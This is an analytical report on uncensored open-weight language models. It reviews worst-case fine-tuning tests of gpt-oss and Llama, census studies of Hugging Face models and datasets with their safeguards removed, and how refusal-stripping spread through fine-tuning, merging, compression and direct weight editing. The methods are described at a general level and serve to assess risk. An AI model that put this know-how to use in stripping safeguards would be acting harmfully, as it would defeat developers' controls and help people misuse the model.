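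Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% in the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from usually below 5% to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With their safeguards on, nearly all the models scored below 0.05.

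The gap therefore widens with size because larger models know more, not because they are more willing than small ones once the refusals are gone. A developer who tests only the finished model would miss the widening gap, because the finished model's score stays about the same at every size while its underlying capability grows.

The same 51 harmful requests with answers were enough to train Llama models of every size, including the one with 405 billion parameters. Larger models did need more hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues could train the largest one only in compressed form, and couldn't apply direct weight editing to it. For very large models, computing equipment may be a tighter constraint than examples.

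They also asked the altered models harmless trivia questions. Further training generally lowered answer quality by 10–30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, even though the 51 training answers were of high quality. Direct weight editing, which uses no written answers, had almost no effect on quality. Its better result on this test further weakens the claim that good examples are the scarce ingredient.

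Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a crude measure. A model that knew nothing would get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, and if it complied with 95% of requests it would score 0.24. That score would mean almost nothing, yet it is well above that of any safeguarded model that knows a lot but refuses. The measure may also overstate the danger, because knowing the answer to a harmless question doesn't guarantee a useful answer to a dangerous one. All ten models come from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The direction of the result is still believable, because larger models in both families do know more and safeguards do little to remove that knowledge, but I wouldn't read much into the size of any particular gap.

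### How far to trust OpenAI's verdict

OpenAI tested the rival open models without altering them as it had altered gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. An altered R1 might well close the gap of only 3–5 points between the altered gpt-oss and the unaltered R1, in which case gpt-oss would add even less danger. It is still worrying that nobody knew how dangerous R1 or Kimi K2 could become if altered in the same way, because this leaves the overall danger from open models uncertain.

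The researchers point out another weakness of comparing a model with existing ones. Each new release can pass the test by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, until these small steps add up to a level of danger that nobody would have approved in one go. They therefore say developers should also consider absolute risk. On that measure, the altered gpt-oss was below High, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

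OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the altered model didn't reach High. OpenAI also asked outsiders to check the method: METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

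One of the recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to remove the test on published protocols from the thresholds. The reviewers thought the test covered the real problems of laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI argued that dropping it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test made the verdict easier to reach, since the altered model failed it. But the model also failed the newer test on unpublished protocols, which OpenAI had added partly in response to the reviewers, so keeping the older test probably didn't change the outcome.

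The larger problem is that no test of this kind can establish a worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that established methods cannot confidently estimate the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues likewise say that better data, more elaborate tools or additional pretraining on the material OpenAI had removed could have produced a more capable model. "Worst case" in their paper's title is best read as the worst result that one well-equipped team obtained.

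I would still give the study a fair amount of weight. OpenAI had an interest in finding the model safe, but it also had better methods than nearly anyone who might misuse the model, and it published results that reflected badly on its own safeguards, including a drop in refusals to near 0%. The comparison with other models is now dated, because its open models are from 2025 and people can download much stronger ones today.

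### Tests of open models in 2026

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found that later developers differed widely in their safety practices and had no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

The most prominent independent test was of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined its cyber capabilities in July 2026, when the model was already in use and its weights were due for release within days. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and set a new record for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's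 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

A model that helps with attacks as released has few refusals to remove, so this kind of misuse doesn't depend on the supply of cooperative examples. An adversary could still try to make K3 more skilled, but it is more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss, and training it would take far more equipment. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run in their assessment, and that they relied on a single benchmark for their overall estimate of its ability.

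In another independent test, a pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models after direct weight editing. This is consistent with the near-zero refusal rate in OpenAI's test, and ordinary users can edit weights this way.

Meta took a lighter approach than OpenAI when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Its model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page reproduces, reports no version trained to be as harmful as possible. Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and rated the risk "moderate or lower". For cybersecurity it inferred the same rating from the fact that Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark, the larger closed model from which Meta distilled it. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.)

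That inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released, but it doesn't cover what an adversary could add with further training. And in biology and chemistry the parent was not a low-risk model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged that Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" there before Meta applied its safeguards. Glimmer's own scores are the better guide to how much of that ability it inherited. They are roughly in line with other models of its size:

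| Biology test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The last row uses the same benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure accuracy in biology. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored about 85% in their test, and a model of around 30 billion parameters now matches that. Scoring methods may differ slightly, but the drop in size is too large for that to matter much. Hardware is now less of an obstacle to altering a model with this much textbook knowledge.

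K3 leads Glimmer by 7 to 17 points on the first three tests, which have the same names as three that SecureBio ran on gpt-oss. The altered gpt-oss led R1 by only 3 to 5 points. Someone who wants a more capable model for biology may gain more by downloading a stronger model than by collecting expert data to improve a weaker one.

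## The 2025 census of uncensored models and their datasets

OpenAI's test showed what a well-equipped team could do with training data. The best evidence of what the makers of uncensored models actually use comes from a census that Lin and colleagues published in August 2025. They traced how models and datasets on Hugging Face were derived from one another, and identified 11,598 uncensored models, 161 refusal-filtered datasets and 398 harmful-answer datasets.

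If good cooperative examples were scarce, most of these models should trace back to a few datasets. The census provides only a partial test of this, because most makers don't record their training data.

### Labelling models by their relatives

Nobody could have tested every model directly. By Lin and colleagues' count, Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Each takes at least ten minutes to install, so one machine would need 13 years just to install them all. The site has kept growing, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models of all kinds.

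Lin and colleagues relied instead on model cards, the pages where makers describe their models. They searched for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for 41 well-known model names, then added models from a directory and from applications that advertised uncensored services. By July 2025 they had collected 17,104 models, whose cards mentioned 1,309 datasets.

Many model cards don't include whether the model refuses anything, but they often list the model it came from or the data used to train it. If someone trained an uncensored model further on harmful answers, the result is probably uncensored too, even if its card doesn't include that. The researchers used these links to build a graph in which every model and dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to anything made from it. Datasets have parents too, since people make them by merging or filtering other datasets or by having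 a model write them.

The graph needs points with known labels to start from. The researchers used 1,218 models whose makers or a directory called them uncensored, and 1,218 models from companies and non-profits whose cards described safety training. They also labelled 171 datasets by hand. Of these, 39 were refusal-filtered, 50 contained harmful content and 82 had gone through safety moderation.

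A program then converted each card into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and updated each point's list by mixing in those of its neighbours:

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u$$

Here $h_u$ is the list for a neighbour $u$, and $W$ is a table of numbers that picks out the useful parts of that list. The attention weight $\alpha_{vu}$ sets how much the neighbour's list contributes to the mixed list for point $v$, and the weights for each point add up to 1. A final step turns the mixed list into a probability for each label. The program learns $W$ and the rule for setting the weights by predicting the known labels and correcting its mistakes, then labels everything else.

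A simplified example shows how the information spreads. Suppose one number stood for each card, from 0 for clearly safe to 1 for clearly uncensored. A model whose card is silent about refusals starts at 0.5, but it has a parent at 0.9 and a dataset at 1. With weights of 0.2 for its own card, 0.3 for the parent and 0.5 for the dataset, its new value is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.87$$

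A compressed copy with an equally uninformative card also starts at 0.5. If its parent has a weight of 0.7, a second round of mixing moves the copy to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.87, or about 0.76. The dataset has therefore affected the copy's label through the parent, even though the copy has no direct link to the dataset.

### How reliable the labels are

Lin and colleagues tested the method by hiding a fifth of the known labels at a time and predicting them from the rest. For models, precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found) were both 98.9%. For datasets, they were 92.5% and 90.6%. Searching the cards for the 15 terms classified 74.2% of the models correctly, and having a language model read each card classified 85.4% correctly.

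The method is probably less accurate on the other models, because the known cases were easy. Their makers had openly called them uncensored or described their safety training, and the researchers left out any candidate for the safe group if their two reviewers disagreed about it. Some of the reported errors come from harder model cards. For example, the program labelled one of Meta's small Llama models uncensored, apparently because its card warned about unpredictable output.

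The researchers also gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that the program had labelled uncensored, and report that the test confirmed all 84 labels. On average, 69.3% of these models' replies contained no refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for 22 models labelled safe. The groups clearly differ, but the paper gives no minimum rate for confirming a label. One merged model in the uncensored group avoided refusal phrases in only 58% of its replies.

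The 84 models weren't a random sample of the census either. They included equal numbers from each of the four routes, so compressed copies, which dominate the census, had no more weight than direct edits. The 22 safe models were parents of sampled models. Nobody tested a random selection of the roughly 5,500 models that the program labelled safe, so the number of uncensored models it missed is unknown.

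The census probably missed some uncensored models. Guo and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions can end a model's refusals, and a model damaged this way would have a safe parent, harmless data and a model card that shows no sign of the damage. The census may also have counted some models that do refuse. Zhang, He and colleagues restored refusals with a single example, and a model repaired this way could still look uncensored because of its ancestry.

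Lin and colleagues call their total a lower bound, since makers can hide what they have done and other sites also host models. But the bound applies only to models that fit their broad definition.

### Base models and the download figures

Including base models affects the census's download figures most. The models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Five base models account for about 50 million of these downloads. One is Mistral's, with 20 million, and the other four are older models from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

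Two instruction-trained models that Mistral released itself account for another 22.6 million downloads. In total, the seven models that their original developers released in this state make up about 40% of all downloads in the census. Many people who downloaded them probably wanted an ordinary base model to build on. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the average is a poor guide to how often a typical model was downloaded.

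*Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 repositories of models that people had modified to weaken safety, a more relevant population than the census's for studying refusal removal. The census doesn't include a count of the base models, or copies of them, among its 11,598 models, so readers can't subtract them to get a comparable total.

Base models also fit the data claim poorly, because they needed no cooperative examples. Data with the refusals filtered out becomes useful only when someone trains a base model to follow instructions.

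### Where the datasets came from

Lin and colleagues read the descriptions of the 559 datasets to find out how people had made them:

| Kind of dataset | Stated origin | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-filtered | Refusals and similar replies deleted from other data | 36 |
| Refusal-filtered | Existing refusal-filtered datasets merged | 53 |
| Refusal-filtered | Unknown | 72 |
| Harmful-answer | Written by language models | 55 |
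| Harmful-answer | Collected from forums, role-play sites and chat services | 28 |
| Harmful-answer | Existing harmful-answer datasets merged or cut down | 28 |
| Harmful-answer | None of these | 287 |

Nearly two thirds of the datasets have origins that don't fit any of the known groups, so the proportions are uncertain. Still, most of the known methods take little work. For 12 of the refusal-filtered datasets, the makers used simple programs that delete any conversation containing a stock phrase, so nobody had to write an answer. Another 81 datasets came from merging or cutting down existing ones, which is even easier.

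Of the 55 datasets written by language models, 11 are explicitly credited to a model that was already uncensored. This weakens the argument that cooperative examples are hard to get because strong models refuse to write them. An uncensored model can write answers for training the next one, which can then do the same, so later models don't need examples from people even if the first one did.

But eleven datasets are under 3% of the harmful-answer total, so the census shows that this happens, not that it is common. A model's answers also can't contain knowledge the model lacks, so these datasets make it easier to spread willingness to answer harmful requests but don't help someone who needs expert material.

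Most of what is known about the contents comes from a small check. The researchers sampled ten datasets, took 500 replies from each, searched them for 227 refusal phrases and had GPT-4o judge whether each was toxic:

| Kind of dataset | Datasets sampled | Replies with a refusal phrase, out of 500 | Toxic replies, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-filtered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful-answer | 2 | 96.5 on average | 376 on average |
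| Ordinary | 7 | 58 on average | 15 on average |

The refusal-filtered dataset contained almost no toxic content, even less than the ordinary datasets, so it could have supplied very few examples of compliance with openly harmful requests. Its lack of refusals is less informative than it seems, because the researchers searched for refusals using 227 phrases taken from the programs that people use to filter such data.

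Refusal phrases appeared in 19% of replies in the two harmful-answer datasets, compared with 12% in the ordinary datasets. Harmful requests attract refusals, and the datasets' makers apparently didn't remove them all, though some of the matches may be warnings attached to real answers. Either way, these datasets were not carefully cleaned, and two are too few to show whether that is typical.

### How many models share a dataset

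Only 637 of the uncensored models list their training datasets. Together they list 719 different datasets, and Lin and colleagues report that each was used by 5.15 uncensored models on average. The census labelled only 559 datasets as refusal-filtered or harmful-answer, so at least 160 of the 719 are of other kinds. Some are ordinary collections for subjects such as coding or medicine, and one model lists 47 datasets. The average therefore measures how often the makers of uncensored models share data of every kind, and is weak evidence of how often they share the data that removes refusals.

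The researchers traced 183 models to refusal-filtered datasets and 454 to harmful-answer datasets. There are 161 known datasets of the first kind and 398 of the second, so each kind has just over one traced model per dataset. Real reuse must be higher, because a model can use several datasets. Still, if such data were scarce, one would expect more models per dataset.

Averages can hide a few very popular datasets. The most popular one in the census was used to train 87 models, or about 14% of those that list their data, so losing it would have affected a noticeable share of makers. It is a dataset with refusals filtered out, not a collection of answers to harmful requests.

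The split between the two kinds of data supports the opposite conclusion. About 71% of the models with documented data used harmful-answer datasets, so most makers who had a choice seem to have preferred direct examples. This fits the finding of Zhang, He and colleagues that harmful examples remove refusals more reliably than harmless ones. The preference is evidence that harmful-answer data is useful, but it doesn't show that the data is scarce.

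The 637 documented cases are a minimum. The census contains 1,620 models made by training, and the makers of about 60% of them named no data. Disclosure is still more common in the census than on Hugging Face as a whole. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the site, of which only 14% had disclosed training datasets. If most of the undocumented models in the census were trained on a few popular datasets, the supply of data would be more concentrated than the census can show.

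Lin and colleagues also labelled the models with all the datasets removed from the graph, and accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.3%. A model's own card and its parents were nearly always enough to classify it, so someone looking for uncensored models gains little by tracing datasets as well. This doesn't show that data had no effect on the models, since so few cards list any datasets.

### Mostly copies

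Two reviewers read the cards to work out how each model came about, and could do so for 11,368 of the 11,598:

| Route | Models | Share of all uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 8,647 | 74.6% |
| Further training, or training from scratch | 1,620 | 14.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 6.4% |
| Direct weight editing | 548 | 4.7% |

The four numbers add up to 11,559, which is 191 more than the number of models classified, probably because some models belong under two routes, such as an edited model that someone also merged. If no model appears more than twice, 191 appear twice. The overlap is under 2% of the total, too small to affect the overall results.

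Three quarters of the census consists of compressed copies. One uncensored model can become a dozen entries when people repackage it for different computers. The total number of uncensored models could rise entirely through such copying, without any new data or any new removal of refusals.

Merging also reuses earlier work. A merge can dilute uncensored behaviour as well as pass it on. In one case, a model that avoided refusal phrases in 85% of its replies was merged with one that did so in 47%, and the merged model did so in 58%. Merging can also add a skill, such as stronger reasoning, without any dataset for it.

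Among the methods that create uncensored behaviour, training was three times as common as direct editing. This is the best support in the census for the data claim, since the people who did the original work mostly used datasets. But the census includes models from as early as March 2022, before direct editing was widely known, so there had been more time to make models by training. By May 2026, directly edited models outnumbered those altered in other ways, according to an NPR story carried by the radio station WYSU.

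The type of training matters too. Of the 562 models whose cards describe it, 523 were trained with lighter methods that change only a small set of weights. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training Llama this way on a hundred harmless examples left its refusals intact, but training it on 5,000 did not. Makers who use these methods probably can't rely on removing refusals by accident, and would need either targeted examples or a lot of data. Hobbyists may therefore depend on data more than experiments with heavier training suggest, although refusal-filtered datasets large enough for this aren't hard to find.

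### Trained models and edited models compared

In the sample of 12 trained and 12 directly edited models, the trained models avoided refusal phrases in 77.6% of replies and the edited ones in 68.0%. The trained models ended 9.6 points higher, but they also started 8.1 points higher. With groups this small, a few unusual models could produce such a gap. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points in compliance between models, chance alone would often separate two groups of 12 by 8 points.

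The trained and edited models are closer in their harmfulness scores. Lin and colleagues had two language models rate replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). GPT-4o gave the trained models an average of 4.43 and the edited ones 4.32, while a Llama model gave both groups an average of 4.40.

These scores also cast doubt on the compliance figures. A plain refusal should score 1. If the 32% of edited models' replies that contained a refusal phrase had all been plain refusals, and every other reply had received the maximum, the average would have been

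$$0.68 \times 5 + 0.32 \times 1 = 3.72$$

GPT-4o's average was 4.32. If it covers all the replies, many of those with a refusal phrase must still have been harmful answers, perhaps with a warning attached. The same calculation for trained models gives at most 4.10, below the reported 4.43. So the phrase search seems to have understated compliance in both groups, and more so for the edited models. The two groups' true compliance rates may be closer than the 9.6-point gap suggests.

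Neither measure tests whether models can give expert help. The sample therefore shows that direct editing works about as well as training at making models willing to answer, but it doesn't show whether models trained on good answers are more capable.

### If every dataset disappeared

Of the models in Lin and colleagues' census, 637 (183 + 454), or 5.5%, have a documented direct link to at least one of the 559 datasets. The other 94.5% are copies, merges, direct edits, base models, unclassified cases, and trained models whose makers named no data.

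Many of those models depend on a dataset indirectly. For example, someone might train a model on harmful answers, and other people might then make four compressed versions of it and merge it with a model that reasons better. Only the first model has a direct link to the data, but the other five inherit the data's effects.

The census doesn't report how many models have such ancestry, but its totals allow a rough estimate. It lists 8,647 compressed copies and 2,951 other models, or about 2.9 copies for each. If people copied all models equally often, the 637 would have about 1,870 copies, for a total of roughly 2,500 models, or 22% of the census. If all 1,620 trained models had relied on the vanished data, the same calculation gives about 6,400 models, or 55%. Merges would add some more. The estimate is crude, because people copy popular models far more than obscure ones, but it shows that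 5.5% is much too low a figure for the share of models that depend at least partly on these datasets.

None of those models would stop working, because a finished model runs without its training data. Anyone could still download, compress and merge the published weights. Deleting the models as well would leave many copies, since Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models (33%) on at least one of five other sites.

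Deleting the public datasets would hurt people who wanted to train new models. About 98% of the datasets that makers listed were on Hugging Face, so the company could have deleted nearly all of the public originals. But everyone who had trained on a dataset had probably downloaded it and could upload it again under another name. People could also replace many of the refusal-filtered datasets by filtering refusals out of ordinary chat data, and could use the surviving uncensored models to write new harmful answers.

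Earlier withdrawals support this. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes collections of face photographs that continued to circulate after they were retracted, sometimes in altered forms, such as versions with masks added to the faces during the pandemic. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that withdrawn datasets often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. Those datasets were large and expensive to rebuild, whereas a set of a hundred cooperative examples is small enough to send by email.

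Removing a dataset could matter more if experts wrote it, few people had a copy and none could reproduce it. The census doesn't identify any such dataset. It also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether fewer new models appeared after a popular dataset went offline. Such a comparison would test the data claim more directly than counting links.

### What people use the models for

Most of the stated purposes need no expert data. Lin and colleagues searched the model cards for descriptions of what each model was for, and a card could fall into several categories. Sexual role-play appeared on 3,446 cards and sexual storytelling on 2,369, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Text from forums and chat services is plentiful and probably good enough for role-play.

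The researchers found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They judged that 29 of the role-play sites had characters users could use for role-play about child sexual abuse. One site claimed over 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. Most of the 52 sites also offered ordinary safety-trained or closed models.

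These are only the sites whose models the researchers could identify. They started with 188 likely candidates and identified the models running on 65 of them.

They also found 229 public software projects on GitHub that used uncensored models, and their reviewers classed 14 of these, or 6%, as built for malicious services. 10a Labs later put the malicious share at 25% of a larger set. The figures may differ because of changes over time and because 10a Labs classified its set with a language model and didn't check the results against human judgements.

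Lin and colleagues found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a paid criminal service. The posts recommended existing models, which readers could download instead of training their own.

Thirty-two posts is a small sample, but a much larger study also found limited use. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that criminals who use AI mostly choose mainstream products, and that claims about jailbroken models teaching people to hack are overstated. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. But the researchers also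 found signs that the guardrails on AI products were limiting new kinds of harm, which would give some criminals a reason to switch to uncensored models as these improve.

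## The growth and distribution of uncensored models, 2023 to 2026

The 2025 census covers a single moment, so it can't show what makes the number of uncensored models rise. Explaining the rise requires a record of when each model appeared, to compare with when new base models, datasets and tools arrived. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, contains the most detailed record up to that date.

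### 8,608 repositories found by keyword

Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". He then discarded image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text. By 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories (folders of files that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 repositories for which he couldn't get a figure.

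This was a small part of the site, which held more than 2 million models by then. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the models in the study combined.

Sokhansanj's keyword list included "roleplay", which also finds models trained to play fictional characters, even if nobody tried to remove their refusals. The search missed any uncensored model whose maker described it in other words. The size of either error is unknown.

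In Sokhansanj's test with 50 harmful requests, the 20 altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the 5 unaltered ones with 19.2%. The standard deviation among the altered models was 11.4 points, so a typical one complied with between 69% and 91%. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% for harmful instructions, such as scripts for defrauding people, and rose least for requests for prejudiced content. Only about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense, which suggests the alterations hadn't broken the models.

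Sokhansanj picked the largest and most recent models in each family that would run on good home hardware, so the 20 models weren't a random sample. The names of 15 indicate direct weight editing, and at least four of these had also received further training. About half of the sample therefore seems to have lost its refusals without any training on written answers. This makes the test poor evidence for Sokhansanj's suggestion that training data matters, but good evidence that technique matters.

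Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the replies, after comparing five language models' labels with his own for 300 randomly chosen replies. GPT-5 agreed with him on which of six categories a reply belonged to in 99.3% of cases, and on whether the reply complied in 99.7%. For the weakest of the five, a Llama model, the figures were 57.3% and 68.3% respectively, so the choice of grader can matter a great deal. He labelled the 300 replies alone, so it is unclear how far the categories depend on his judgement, but grading errors couldn't plausibly produce a difference of 61 points.

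### A few accounts serve most of the downloads

A small number of accounts dominate distribution:

| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of tracked downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |
| The other 1,283 | 14.2% |

The top five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads. (The study's abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65, but the results section shows that it was five.) These five averaged about 5.2 million downloads each, while the accounts outside the top 20 averaged fewer than 5,000. The largest account, which appears to belong to one person, hosted 1,593 repositories and served 21.5% of the downloads.

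Sokhansanj infers that making a reliable uncensored model takes skill and resources, and that users go to uploaders with good reputations. The second inference is more convincing. Several of the busiest accounts seem to belong to people who routinely convert and host other people's models. Repackaging a thousand models takes computers, storage and patience, but not knowledge of how to remove refusals. The concentration is therefore mostly evidence about distributors, and far more people could be making the original alterations.

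The ranking is based on all-time downloads, so it also reflects past activity. One of the top accounts made many of the popular early compressed copies but has since become less active.

Hosting looks more concentrated than dataset use. One account held 18.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study. In the census by Lin and colleagues, makers named the most popular dataset for 87 models, which is under 1% of the total and about 14% of the models with any data listed. The comparison is only suggestive, because poor disclosure could hide a good deal of dataset reuse. Still, anyone looking for a small group that many users depend on would find it more easily among repackagers than among dataset makers.

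### Files that fit on home computers

Repackaging matters because it determines which machines can run a model. The most common size in the study was 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes, so such a model needs roughly

$$8.1 \text{ billion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 16 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A good gaming graphics card has 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with about 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops can handle. This compression loses some accuracy, but usually leaves the model good enough for everyday use.

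At least 53.5% of the repositories contained files in a format designed for home computers. If the model doesn't fit on the graphics card, the format lets the machine keep part of it in ordinary memory, though it then runs more slowly. Repositories with labels indicating compression accounted for 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. Sokhansanj concludes that the compressed copies are mainly infrastructure, and that people prefer full-precision models because they are easier to alter again.

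The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj took the precision from labels without inspecting the files and treated repositories with no label as full precision. All seven models he tested from the largest account were in the home-computer format. If they are typical of the account, most of its 21.5% of downloads were of files for home use, which would be more than 10.1% even without other accounts. Many compressed files would then have been counted in the wrong group.

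Usage habits could also distort the comparison. Someone who runs a model at home downloads it once and keeps the file, but someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session may download it every time. The cloud user can add far more downloads to the total, and is more likely to have a machine that can run the full-precision version.

### Base models, uploaders or datasets

Sokhansanj plotted the number of new repositories by month. Growth first accelerated around the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, and again after Mistral's first releases that autumn. Further waves of new repositories accompanied later model families, and growth was fastest in the second half of 2024.

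The choice of parent models changed as well. Qwen models made up 16.6% of the uncensored repositories created before March 2025 and 32.1% of those created afterwards. The share of Google's Gemma family rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. People seem to alter whichever open models are good and popular at the time, as one would expect if uncensored models follow developments in base models.

Microsoft's Phi family may be an exception. Its share fell from 3.5% to 1.4% even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, but his test included no Phi model, and people may instead have lost interest in the family.

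Monthly growth slowed in 2025, which he attributes to a shortage of notable new base models. This explanation is hard to accept, since Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss all came out that year. The curve also includes only repositories that still existed in September 2025. Older models have had longer to disappear, so it probably undercounts the early months.

Even if jumps in uncensored models perfectly matched base model releases, data could still be a constraint, because an uncensored version can only appear after the model it comes from. A better test is how quickly the altered versions follow. The developer of one automated editing tool claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The Combating Terrorism Center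 says people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight systems within days.

Nobody could write a serious set of examples for a new model in 90 minutes, so people who work this fast must use existing data or none at all. Existing data stays useful because a dataset is just text and can train any model. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same 51 requests and answers on Llama models of every size. Even for makers who rely on training, then, the examples only have to be written once and can be reused on each new base model.

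New base models seem to largely determine when uncensored models appear and how capable they are. A few uploaders seem to determine how many copies there are and how easily people can run them. Datasets have no visible effect on the timing, but nobody has compared their release dates with Sokhansanj's curve because he didn't record those dates.

### The shift to direct weight editing

Hugging Face listed about 600 directly edited models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to Michigan Public. The site as a whole grew much more slowly over a roughly similar period. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models alone at about 700,000 in June 2024, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports 2,669,509 public models of every kind on 28 February 2026, so the total grew less than fourfold in those 20 months.

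The 6,000 listings include compressed copies of edited models, which usually keep the label, so fewer than 6,000 models were edited separately. The census had about 2.9 compressed copies for each uncompressed model. At that ratio, the listings would come from around 1,500 originals. This is a rough guess, because automated tools have made originals easier to produce and the ratio may have fallen.

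One tool may account for a large part of the growth. Its developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the newspaper doesn't describe any independent check. If the figures are right, the models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, compared with about 5,500 in Sokhansanj's study, which included older models that had more time to accumulate downloads.

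Direct weight editing needs no written answers, so the supply of cooperative examples can't have driven or limited the tenfold rise in models made this way. That rise is probably the strongest evidence from the ecosystem against the claim that data is the main constraint on the number of uncensored models.

A defender of the claim could argue that data was the main constraint until about 2024, when a method that doesn't need examples removed it. The number of models would then have risen sharply, much as it did.

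Direct editing already worked without written answers in 2024, when there were only about 600 uncensored models, so the availability of the method alone doesn't explain the later growth. The main change after that was that editing became easier. The chief executive of Alice, an AI security company, told NPR that the work used to require a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory, and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Reporters at the Financial Times altered Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. This suggests that a lack of skill had limited the number of uncensored models earlier, although the two counts are too far apart to show exactly when the growth took place.

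People also made many uncensored models before direct editing spread. Sokhansanj's curve had been rising since mid-2023, and the census included three times as many trained models as directly edited ones. Any shortage of examples in those years did not stop the growth.

In a pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models requests about terrorism and graded roughly 90 replies from each, according to an article the Combating Terrorism Center published in July 2026. Two of the models were publicly available versions whose safeguards outsiders had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Because the study included only two such models, it is weak evidence of how edited models typically behave.

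Training data could still be useful after a model has been edited. The same article warns that editing can make a model perform worse and that its effect on the largest models is uncertain. Some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test had been edited and then trained further. Such training might repair damage, remove the remaining refusals or add a skill, and each requires suitable examples. The spread of direct editing therefore weakens the data claim about models' willingness to answer but has little effect on the claim about their capability.

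### An uncensored model as a paid service

Until recently, people who wanted an uncensored model usually had to run it themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 offered on a large marketplace for hosted models. The smaller websites that Lin and colleagues found mostly sold sexual role-play.

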